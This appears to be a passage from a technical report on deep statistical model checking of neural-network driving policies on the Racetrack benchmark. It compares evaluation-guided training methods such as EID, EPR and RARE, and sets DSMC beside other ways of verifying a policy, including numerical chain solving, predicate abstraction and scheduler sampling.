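With goal probability as the score, DQN improved on Maze and River, mostly in the difficult regions. On Barto-big its average goal probability did not rise, which the researchers attribute to the map's simpler structure. For dueling DQN on Maze, evaluation stages made little difference to the goal probability over the whole map, but it was clearly higher with them in the dead ends and other selected cells.

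The results on MiniGrid were similar for DQN, which improved across the grid, with larger gains in the narrow passages and the cells furthest from the goal. The results for dueling DQN were mixed. EPR raised the goal probability, while EID slightly lowered the average over the grid but helped in the difficult cells.

The actor–critic remained poor. On Maze it drove perfectly from cells near the goal line but never reached the goal from most of the map. EID enlarged the area from which the actor–critic succeeded and considerably raised its goal probability on Barto-big, but these networks still could not match DQN. The formula for EID may be part of the reason. If the score is near zero over most of the map, a cell just outside the mastered area gets the same weight as one at the far end of the map, although a car starting near the mastered area is much more likely to reach the goal by chance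 and learn from it.

### Best runs and uncounted simulations

The 2023 results come from the best of several training runs for each method, because deep reinforcement learning is sensitive to the random seed. The methods shared the same seeds, so their first 10,000 episodes were identical, which makes the comparison fairer. But the best run does not show how often a method works, and a small difference between two best runs may be due to chance.

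All methods also had the same number of training episodes, but this count leaves out the simulations in the evaluation stages. These stages allowed an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, for which the Okamoto bound requires 738 runs per cell. Maze has 606 possible starting cells, so one analysis takes 447,228 runs, and ten analyses take about 40 times as many runs as the training.

The difference is smaller in computing time. On Meerkamp's machine, which ran many simulations in parallel, one analysis of Maze took about 230 seconds and 1,000 training episodes took about 40. At those speeds, ten analyses would add 38 minutes to 73 minutes of training. Meerkamp analysed the network after every 1,000 episodes, so the analyses took almost six times as long as the training. A baseline that used the extra time for more episodes would be a fairer comparison, although more episodes might not help in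 regions that ordinary training neglects.

The scores may also not need to be this accurate. In 10,000 training episodes with evenly spread starts, about 16 begin in each cell of Maze. Their outcomes would give an estimate of the goal probability without extra simulation. This estimate would typically be off by about 0.1 and would be affected by the random accelerations that the car still makes during training, but it may be good enough for choosing where to practise. The study does not include such a baseline, so it shows that favouring weak regions helps but not that DSMC is needed to find them.

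### Averages over ten runs

The thesis gives firmer evidence than the later article on how consistent the gains are. Meerkamp trained one ordinary network per map until its learning curve levelled off, then continued training from that network ten times with each method, using different seeds. From each training run, Meerkamp picked the network with the highest average goal probability, analysed it again with 26,492 runs per cell, and averaged the ten results. For ordinary DQN, Meerkamp chose from the same number of analyses, although they were not used in training. In the table, EID is the early form without a minimum priority, and the next column combines it with a form of EPR. Meerkamp marked the hard cells by hand.

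| Map | Cells | Ordinary DQN | EID | EID and EPR | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barto-big | All | 95.76% | 95.70% | 95.88% | 98.91% |
| | Hard | 90.25% | 90.81% | 91.09% | 97.08% |
| Ring | All | 93.21% | 93.44% | 93.26% | 98.19% |
| | Hard | 87.81% | 89.28% | 88.92% | 96.45% |
| Narrow alley | All | 97.40% | 98.55% | 98.42% | 99.43% |
| | Hard | 32.91% | 74.14% | 75.43% | 79.78% |
| River | All | 81.99% | 84.69% | 84.38% | 96.73% |
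| | Hard | 46.10% | 58.12% | 60.35% | 89.20% |
| Maze | All | 87.13% | 92.95% | 92.12% | 97.37% |
| | Hard | 59.78% | 86.46% | 84.77% | 95.95% |

On Barto-big and Ring, the differences are small enough to be chance. On the other three maps, the gains in the hard cells range from 12 to 43 percentage points, too large to be explained by one lucky seed. However, all ten runs on a map continued from the same network, so the averages do not show how much the results depend on that network. The hard cells of River also remained almost 30 points below the optimum.

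Ordinary training can fail in a small region of a map, as it did on Narrow alley, another of Meerkamp's maps. The car can take a long, easy road to the goal or a tight zigzag shortcut. With 10% noise, even a perfect driver who starts in the middle of the shortcut must brake successfully five times in a row, which has probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The correct actions there are easy to learn because most others soon end in a wall. But few episodes begin in the shortcut, and those that do are short, so they supply very few of the experiences in the buffer. The ordinary network repeatedly lost what it had learned there, and starting episodes in the shortcut more often largely solved the problem.

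### Weak regions and merely difficult ones

The shortcut also shows a flaw in both methods. Even a network that drives it perfectly scores only 0.59 in the middle, so EID and EPR keep treating that cell as weak when there is nothing left to learn. A cell with a score of 0.9 gets little attention even if the optimum there is 1. Meerkamp noted that the ideal measure would be the distance from the optimum, but a developer who could compute the optimum would not need the method.

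In their 2025 paper, Gros and colleagues replaced the score with an estimate of this distance, called regret:

R(s) = E\*(s) − E(s) ≈ E_best(s) − E(s).

E\*(s) is the best score that any policy could achieve from state s. Since it is unknown, the method uses E_best(s), the best score that earlier evaluation stages found for s or for states close to it. If there is no earlier score, E_best(s) is 1.

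Suppose the network now scores 0.55 in the shortcut, where its best score so far is 0.59, and 0.70 in an ordinary bend, where its best is 0.95. With a minimum priority of 0.2, the old weights are 0.65 for the shortcut and 0.50 for the bend. The regret-based weights are 0.24 and 0.45, so training now favours the bend, where the network has more to gain.

The approximation works well for skills that the network has lost, but it can miss skills that the network never had. If the network has always scored 0.2 in some part of the map, its best earlier score there is also 0.2, so the estimated regret is zero even if a good policy would nearly always succeed. Because of the minimum priority, the network still practises in such places, but no more than in places it has mastered.

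To test the idea, the researchers extended Maze with a narrow alley at the bottom, where even the best driver often crashes. Training without regret returned to the alley too often. Regret-based starts kept training there long enough for the networks to learn the alley before moving on, and these networks achieved a clearly higher average return and goal probability. Regret therefore helps on a map designed to require it, but the test doesn't show how often ordinary tasks have this problem.

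### Tasks with only one starting point

EID and EPR need many possible starting states spread across the task. If every episode begins in the same state, there is only one region, so EID starts there with probability 1 whatever the region's score, and EPR gives every experience the same priority. In the Racetrack experiments, the car could start in any free cell, which avoided this problem.

Müller (2022), in *DSMC Evaluation Stages with Restart*, proposed storing some of the states that the car visits and using them as additional starting points. The bachelor's thesis compared four ways of choosing these states, based on random selection, crashes, value estimates and novelty. The 2025 method, called RARE, combines stored states with regret. It adds a visited state to its archive if it meets one of two conditions:

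- The network's value for the state does not fit the reward and the value of the next state, which suggests that the estimate is poor.
- The state is unfamiliar. To measure this, a second network learns to predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialized one. Its predictions are good for states it has often seen and bad for new ones.

Before each evaluation stage, the program reduces the archive to a fixed size while keeping the states varied. On Maze it kept 151 states, so a stage needs about a quarter of the runs needed to analyse all 606 cells. Later episodes can start in an archived state if the simulator can be set to any state. Otherwise, a separate policy has to drive the car there first.

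RARE also has to keep training the network on the original task, so it multiplies the weights of the original starting states by 1 − ψ and those of archived states by ψ. Here ψ is the average score from the original starting states, kept between 0.2 and 0.8. Training therefore gives more weight to the start line while the network does badly from there, and shifts towards archived states as it improves.

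Gros and colleagues compared RARE with DQN and with Go-Explore, a method that also returns to stored states but chooses those it has visited least. On one map, DQN reached the goal from the start cells with probability 0.50, Go-Explore with 0.65 and RARE with 0.74. RARE also performed better than the baselines on Maze and on Hansen-bigger, a map with a longer route, but about the same on River. In a MiniGrid world with a door, moving obstacles and about 30 billion states, DQN never found the goal. Go-Explore did find it, and RARE performed better than Go-Explore.

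These figures are averages over several training runs, which is better than reporting only the best run. But the averages exclude every run in which the network never reached the goal, and the paper does not report how many there were. A method that failed in half of its runs could therefore look as good as one that always worked.

*Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Scherer, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, extended the method to simulated robots whose positions and controls vary continuously. It added RARE to two widely used learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and tested them on tasks from Safety Gymnasium, after modifying the software to restore earlier states. Unlike Racetrack, these tasks give rewards throughout a run. In a task of driving in a circle, RARE often raised the average probability of surviving an episode or made the results less variable, especially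 with the original rewards. The size of the benefit depended on the robot, the task, the rewards and how well the algorithm performed without RARE. Results on a second task, reaching a goal, were promising but preliminary.

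## What the estimates guarantee beside other ways of checking a policy

A DSMC result applies to one network, in one model, from one starting state. For example, an analyst may be 95% confident that a certain network, starting at rest from a certain cell at 20% noise, reaches the goal with a probability within 0.01 of 0.93. Other methods can compute the exact probability, prove that a crash is impossible or check single decisions, but they need a smaller model or access to the network's weights, or they establish something other than the probability of reaching the goal.

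### What each part of the statement covers

An estimate applies only to the set of weights that was tested, because copies saved during the same training run can differ greatly. Even storing the weights in a less precise number format could matter, since a tiny shift in the estimated returns can change which acceleration the car uses. An authority should therefore test the exact version that the product will use.

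The starting state includes the velocity, so an estimate for a car at rest does not cover one that is already moving.

The number of runs needed grows slowly as the required confidence rises. Under the Okamoto bound, reducing the chance of an error above 0.01 from 5% to one in a billion increases the runs per cell from 18,445 to about 107,000. Sampling error is therefore a minor reason to doubt a DSMC result, except when crashes are too rare to show up in the runs. Errors in the model are a more serious reason for doubt.

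### Errors in the model

Running more simulations cannot correct an error in the model. While working on the three-dimensional viewer TraceVis, the Saarland group noticed that some cars that started at speed towards a wall did not crash. Klauck reports that the cause was a wrong initial value in the vehicle automaton, which the group had introduced when changing the model to export data for the viewer. The error could not have shown up on the flat maps because all their cars start at rest. The simulator's error bounds still held, but they applied to a game with slightly different rules from the intended one.

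A model without such mistakes can still misrepresent the world. Suppose a driver has to brake successfully three times in a row. If the model assumes that each attempt fails 20% of the time, the probability that all three succeed is 0.8³, or about 51%. If the real failure rate is 25%, the probability is only 42%, so the estimate is off by about nine percentage points, nine times the permitted sampling error.

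The model also assumes that each acceleration fails independently of the others. The early driver in the corridor had two chances to brake and crashed with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the failures came from an icy patch that covered both cells, the second attempt would fail whenever the first did, and the crash probability would be 0.2. Measuring the failure rate would not reveal this dependence, because the rate is 20% in both cases.

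Analysts can repeat the analysis at several noise levels, but testing only the lowest and highest plausible levels is not enough. More noise can help a network that drives badly, so the worst result may lie between the two. In the stress test on Barto-big, for example, the network's probability of reaching the goal rose slightly in a small area near the start line when the noise increased from 20% to 50%. Klauck explains that the extra noise carried the car out of a region where the network had learned to stop or drive in circles.

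Every method that relies on a formal model shares these problems. The table compares DSMC with four alternatives.

| Method | What it establishes | What it needs | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSMC | A probability for one starting state, with a stated error and confidence | A model to simulate, calls to the network | Number and length of runs |
| Solving the induced chain | The probability for every state in the chain, without sampling error | A finite formal model, calls to the network | Number of states the network can reach |
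| Predicate abstraction | Proof that no run reaches an unsafe state | A formal model, the network's weights, suitable predicates | Size of the network, number of groups of states |
| Scheduler sampling | A level of performance that some policy achieves | A model to simulate | Rarity of good policies |
| Single-decision verification | Proof that the network obeys a rule for all inputs in a region | The network's weights, a rule for its outputs | Size of the network and the region |

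### Solving the network's chain numerically

Once a network has fixed every choice, a model checker can solve the resulting Markov chain numerically instead of sampling runs from it. COOL-MC, a tool that combines reinforcement learning with the model checker Storm, builds this chain from the initial state. It queries the network for an action, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. Storm then computes the probability. The chain contains only states that the network can reach, so it may be much smaller than the full model.

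Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extended this method to policies that choose their actions at random. If such a policy picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

Σ π(a | s) · T(s, a)(s′),

where the sum runs over all actions a. If the policy picks "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, this contributes 0.06 to the probability of moving there.

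For policies that choose actions at random, COOL-MC had used only the most probable action, which can give a completely different result. In a game where a climber must avoid falling objects, this shortcut gave a collision probability of 0, while the policy's actual collision probability was 1. An analyst using DSMC can make the same mistake by turning a random policy into a fixed one before testing it. The correct analysis of the climbing game took 1,313 seconds instead of 146, because the chain grew from 8,192 to 40,960 states. Almost all of that time went into building the chain.

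The network can be any size, since the method only queries it for actions. But the policy must have no memory, and the model must have finitely many states and actions.

This method should be feasible on the original Racetrack maps. mcsta has already computed the optimum for Barto-big at 50% noise, which required considering all nine accelerations in every state, whereas a network's chain has only one per state. At the 1 to 4 milliseconds per network call that the Saarland group measured, calling the network for all of the nearly 120,000 combinations of position and velocity would take two to eight minutes. At 18 milliseconds per state, the speed of the faster analysis of the climbing game, it would take about 36 minutes. Computing a crash probability of one in a million would be no harder than computing one of 30%.

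The numerical method may take less computation than sampling even for a single starting point. If a good network on a small track reaches only about 600 states from the start line, as an optimal driver can, building its chain takes about 600 network calls. The adaptive sampling rule needs at least 489 runs, each with several calls.

Sampling has an advantage when there are too many reachable states to visit or store. For a map of the whole track, even the finer grids in the scalability study may not have that many. If cars on the finest grid reach speeds of up to 11 in each direction, there are about 13 million combinations of position and velocity. Calling the network for all of them would take 4 to 15 hours, compared with about 500 hours for the sampled map.

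However, this estimate assumes a compact model. The JANI model of that grid has almost 150 million states, and models of that size can be difficult for mcsta to check. In tests by D'Argenio and colleagues on Racetrack variants with two objectives, mcsta took 52 minutes on a model with 28 million states and had not finished one with 59 million after an hour. A single network's chain should be easier to check, since it has one objective and no choices left to resolve.

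Sampling has a clearer advantage with a second car, because two cars on Barto-big have up to 14 billion possible states, counting the positions and velocities of both. A network that keeps to a few routes would reach only some of these states, so the analyst could try to build the chain first and switch to sampling if the chain grew too large.

Numerical results can also contain errors. Value iteration usually stops when its numbers barely change from one sweep to the next, which does not guarantee that they are close to the true values. Interval iteration avoids this problem by tightening a lower and an upper bound on the true value until the two are close together.

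### Proving that a crash is impossible

Predicate abstraction can prove that a network never reaches an unsafe state. The analyst groups states by a few true-or-false statements, called predicates, such as "the car's speed is at most 2". A step from one group to another counts as possible if the network's action leads there from at least one state in the first group. A solver either finds such a state or proves that there is none. If no sequence of possible steps leads from the starting group to an unsafe one, no real run can reach an unsafe state, because every real step between groups counts as possible.

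On a dry track, a useful predicate would be "the car can still stop before the wall", which groups together all the states where this is true. If the solver proves that the network never takes the car out of this group, a car that starts in it can never crash, however many states the group contains. If the solver finds a state from which the network takes the car out of the group, the alarm may be false, because the car may never reach that state. The analyst can then add predicates to separate that state from the others in the group.

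*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* describes how Vinzent and colleagues (2022) applied this method to neural policies in planning problems with unsafe conditions. It outperformed abstraction that ignored the policy, and it was more widely applicable than listing all states or checking runs up to a fixed length. But the analyst needed both the network's weights and a formal model, and had to supply the predicates by hand, though Vinzent and Hoffmann have since automated that choice. Most techniques for speeding up the method work only for networks whose neurons replace negative results with zero, as those in the Racetrack networks do.

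On a slippery track, a policy often cannot be proved safe because a crash is possible. Suppose the car starts at rest in a cell from which no straight path leads to the goal. Once it is moving, every later acceleration might fail, and the car would then continue straight until it hit a wall or left the map. Any policy that sets off from this cell therefore has some chance of crashing. Predicate abstraction could show only that a crash is possible, so it could not distinguish a network that crashes in 0.01% of runs from one that crashes in 90%.

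The method could still prove other useful properties under noise, for instance that a network never exceeds a certain speed or, in other models, never proposes an impossible action. Sampling can only make such claims plausible.

Some methods combine abstraction with probabilities. Gross and Spieker describe work by Bacci and Parker that groups continuous states and gives each transition between groups a range of probabilities. These ranges can bound the risk for a whole region of starting states, whereas DSMC tests one state at a time. However, these methods must analyse the network's internals, and Gross and Spieker report that they scale poorly to networks with many layers and neurons.

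### Sampling policies instead of testing one

Lightweight scheduler sampling generates many policies at random, tests each by simulation and keeps the best. It stores a whole policy as a single 32-bit number σ. In a state s with k possible actions, the simulator chooses action number

(H(σ.s) mod k) + 1,

where σ.s is the policy number followed by the state, and H is a hash function, which turns its input into a seemingly random number. The same σ and s always give the same action, so each σ defines a memoryless policy without a table of decisions.

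There are about 4.3 billion such numbers, but choosing one of nine accelerations in each of 120,000 states gives 9^120,000 possible memoryless policies. Few of these policies are good. Suppose a drive on a dry road takes 15 decisions, each in a different state, and three of the nine accelerations are acceptable each time. A random policy completes the drive with probability (1/3)¹⁵, or about one in 14 million. Noise makes success even rarer, because the policy must also choose well in the states the car reaches after failed accelerations.

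In *The Modest State of Learning, Sampling, and Verifying Strategies*, Hartmanns and Klauck compared this approach with deep learning and exhaustive model checking on Racetrack. Their experiments show trade-offs between the methods, whose goals differ. Planning and machine learning aim to find a good policy, while verification aims to determine a probability and produces the policy as a by-product. Hartmanns and Klauck conclude that users need tools that combine finding, evaluating, comparing and explaining policies.

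In November 2025, D'Argenio and colleagues extended scheduler sampling to several objectives. In their version of Racetrack, the car may leave the track but is penalized for it, and the method looks for the best trade-offs between a shorter route and a lower penalty. It sampled fewer than 10,000 policies per experiment and took at most 77 seconds on any Racetrack model. The largest model had about 720 million states, and mcsta could not solve it within an hour.

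The quality of the results is harder to judge. The researchers calculated the factor by which they would have to scale each result to cover the true trade-off curve, where 1 is perfect. The best experiments reached 1.00 on small versions of a track called Tiny and 1.19 on the smallest version of Barto-big, but on most other Racetrack models with a known curve the factor was always infinite. The factor can be infinite even if the policies are good, because the best possible penalty may be 0 and the sampled policies may come close without reaching it. Different random seeds also gave noticeably different curves on the same model.

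Scheduler sampling can give only a lower bound on the best achievable performance, because a finite sample may always miss a better policy. This bound can still help an analyst who uses DSMC on a model too large for mcsta. If a sampled policy clearly beats the network from some cell, the network is not optimal there, though it may still be far from optimal even if no sampled policy beats it. The analyst has to test the winning policy again with fresh runs, as with the best of several saved networks.

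### Checking single decisions

Much of the research on verifying neural networks concerns single outputs. For Racetrack, one might verify that the network always brakes when the car is moving at speed 1 towards a wall two cells ahead. Interval analysis starts with a range for each input and calculates the range each output can take. If the range of one acceleration lies entirely above the others, the network chooses that acceleration everywhere in the input region. Otherwise, the analysis splits the region into smaller parts and repeats the calculation on each.

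The 2023 review describes a method by Corsi and colleagues (2021) that calculates how much of the input region makes the network violate a rule. It needs the network's weights but no model of how the car moves. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* estimates the probability of a violation by sampling inputs, which works for larger networks than formal verification can handle. Neither technique is necessary on the original Racetrack maps, because an analyst can check all 120,000 states in a few minutes.

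Even a complete check of individual decisions does not show how the car will drive over a whole run. A network may break a rule in only 0.1% of states, but if every run passes through one of them, the car may crash every time. The passive imitation network's high share of optimal actions was similarly misleading about how well it drove.

A network can also satisfy a sensible rule and still crash. For example, it may always brake near a wall but approach too fast to stop in time. Adding a rule against high speed would help, but a car that never moves would satisfy both rules without reaching the goal.

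Checking single decisions is enough to prove safety if the rule describes a set of safe states that the car can never leave. The analyst has to show that, from every state in the set, every possible outcome of the network's action is also in the set. This requires a model of the car's movement as well as the network, and amounts to the proof by predicate abstraction on the dry track. Klauck mentions a related approach called Neuro-Aware Program Analysis, which checks the whole system by combining an analyser for ordinary programs with one for neural networks.

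### Whether an estimate counts as verification

The 2023 review lists DSMC under formal verification rather than testing, alongside predicate abstraction and interval analysis. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) likewise places it under model checking. The 2023 review defines verification methods as those that aim to prove a policy safe and return either a confirmation or a counterexample. DSMC doesn't fit this definition because it returns a probability. According to the review, such informative results are an advantage, since a yes or no gives engineers little help in fixing a policy.

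The best argument against calling DSMC verification is that it cannot rule out any failure, whereas a proof rules out every failure within its scope. A run may still crash after thousands of successful ones, and the result for one cell does not cover its neighbour. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* also works with probabilities, and it explicitly distinguishes its approach from formal verification. The objection is stronger on the original Racetrack maps, because the analyst could probably have calculated the probabilities there without sampling.

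Deep statistical model checking (DSMC) tests a precisely defined property of the whole system, with an error that the analyst can choose in advance. It works without access to the network's weights, which a supplier may want to keep secret, and on models far too large to solve numerically. Even the best driver may crash on a slippery road, so an authority has to decide how much risk to accept and then check whether the network's risk stays below that level.

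"Verification" is a reasonable word when the claim is about a probability, such as that the car reaches the goal from the start line in at least 90% of runs, but it is misleading when the claim is that the car never crashes. In either case, the word applies only to the model.

The review also notes that few studies compare methods for checking neural policies. Racetrack would suit such a study well, because researchers could measure the other methods' accuracy against numerical solutions of the Markov chains that the networks induce.
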